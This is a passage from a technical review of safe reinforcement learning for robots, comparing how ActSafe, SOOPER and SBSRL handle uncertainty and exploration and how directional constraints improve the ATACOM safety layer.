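All three theorems assume calibrated uncertainty, meaning that with high probability the true dynamics lie within the stated bounds for every state and action at once. A Gaussian process provides such bounds if the user knows the noise level and the norm of the dynamics. But Gaussian processes become too slow on large datasets, so the larger experiments train an ensemble of neural networks on the same data from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty.

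| Method | What the theorem requires | What the neural-network version uses |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Worst-case cost over all plausible models | Predicted cost plus a hand-tuned multiple of the networks' disagreement |
| SOOPER | Calibrated bounds and known cost and reward functions | Ensemble disagreement and learned cost and reward functions |
| SBSRL | Enough samples that one is close to the plant | Five networks |

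The networks' predictions usually differ where there is no training data, so their spread is a useful warning. But the predictions can also match and all be wrong, for instance if the training data includes no driving on a wet floor. Vignola and colleagues state that their neural-network version is a heuristic and that the theorems do not apply to it.

Five models are few even under ideal conditions. Suppose the five networks and the true plant were independent draws from the same distribution. If the highest cost predicted by the networks equalled the budget, a policy chosen beforehand would exceed the budget on the plant with probability 1/6. With 30 sampled models, the probability would be 1/31. Optimizing the policy raises this probability, because the search favours policies whose cost all the networks underestimate.

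Five networks were enough in these tests. On the cart task, Vignola and colleagues found that a larger ensemble left a wider safety margin and slightly reduced performance. Versions that use only the average prediction were less safe with both Gaussian processes and networks, which also supports pessimism. This is good evidence that taking disagreement into account helps, but the tests cover only a few tasks and starting conditions, so they don't replace the missing guarantee.

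The networks also need data before their disagreement is a meaningful measure of uncertainty. As and colleagues call it impractical to ensure safety with randomly initialized networks and no other prior knowledge. ActSafe addresses this problem with a warm-up of 200 episodes without a safety requirement, SOOPER with a conservative policy, and SBSRL with recorded data. Only ActSafe's warm-up has the learner itself act without protection. The other two methods depend on data that someone collected safely or on a good enough simulator.

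### Which uncertainty the methods reduce

The exploration terms in ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all use ‖σ_n(s, a)‖, which combines the uncertainty in every state variable, whether or not it affects the task. The norm also depends on the units. Recording a cart's position in centimetres instead of metres makes its uncertainty 100 times as large, which may change how the learner explores even though the task is the same.

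ActSafe's first phase therefore reduces uncertainty in general, subject to safety constraints. SOOPER and SBSRL are partly targeted because they also optimise for reward, which keeps them near behaviour useful for the task. But neither method weights model errors by their effect on the final policy, which TOPLE does for linear plants. Between two safe routes with the same predicted reward, SOOPER chooses the more uncertain one, even if the uncertainty is irrelevant. SBSRL does not favour uncertain routes, but it counts irrelevant uncertainty towards its threshold.

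The experiments suggest that the better kind of exploration depends on how often the agent is rewarded. On the pendulum, where the reward guides the agent at every step, SBSRL's more selective exploration was faster than ActSafe's. When the only reward was at the goal, ActSafe's general exploration had a clear advantage, because the reward gives an agent no guidance until it first reaches the goal. General exploration can also be necessary to establish that a better policy is safe, since uncertainty about an unrewarding region may keep that policy out of the safe set.

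### Limits at every time step with a known model

A budget for expected cost suits light contact with a tyre better than a collision with a person. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, impose limits at every time step instead:

maximize the expected discounted reward subject to kᵢ(s_t) ≤ 0 for every constraint i and every time t.

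Their method extends ATACOM, a safety layer that changes the learner's action before the robot carries it out. The engineer must supply formulas for the constraints and a model of the form ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)u. ATACOM adds a slack variable μᵢ to each constraint, so that kᵢ(s) + μᵢ = 0, and converts the learner's action into a motion that preserves this equation. As μᵢ approaches zero, the layer slows movement along the direction of the constraint.

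Suppose a robot moves along a line with ds/dt = u and must stay below a wall at 3. The constraint is s − 3 ≤ 0, so μ is the distance to the wall. With ATACOM's exponential rule, A = e^(βμ) − 1, the layer multiplies the commanded speed by A/√(1 + A²). For β = 1, this factor is 0.86 at a distance of 1 and 0.10 at a distance of 0.1. The factor also slows the robot when it backs away, so a robot near the wall leaves slowly and collects much of its data there.

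Directional constraints remove this side effect. The layer compensates for the plant's own drift, then calculates whether the action would raise or lower each kᵢ. It restricts the action only for the constraints it would move the robot toward. At a distance of 0.1, the robot can therefore back away at nearly full speed but approach at only a tenth of full speed. Magliano and colleagues argue that this preserves ATACOM's safety guarantee because it changes only actions that were already safe. The guarantee assumes that the model and the constraints are exact and that the robot has enough independent controls for the constraints active at any moment.

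The simulation experiments used 15 random seeds and covered air hockey with a KUKA robot arm, air hockey with a simpler planar arm, and a quadrotor following a moving target around an obstacle. Directional constraints led to faster learning than the original ATACOM in every task and generally to better final performance. Both versions had close to zero violations. The new version had slightly more in the first epochs, when it moves more freely, and usually the same number or fewer later.

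SAC, the underlying learning algorithm, could not learn the KUKA task without the safety layer. On the quadrotor and the acceleration-controlled planar arm, SAC alone performed better than the constrained methods but still broke the limits at the end of training. In another test, where the learner had to estimate the constraints from data, directional constraints sped up learning on the planar arm under velocity control but had no clear effect under acceleration control.

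The method makes exploration more efficient, but the exploration is still naive. SAC draws actions at random from a Gaussian distribution, with a safety layer added, and doesn't target the task or aim to reduce uncertainty in general. The method doesn't need to learn the dynamics to stay safe because the engineer supplies them.

It is therefore only as robust as the engineer's model. Magliano and colleagues note that faster motions in the KUKA task may cause small violations, because the model leaves out the motors' torques and low-level controller.
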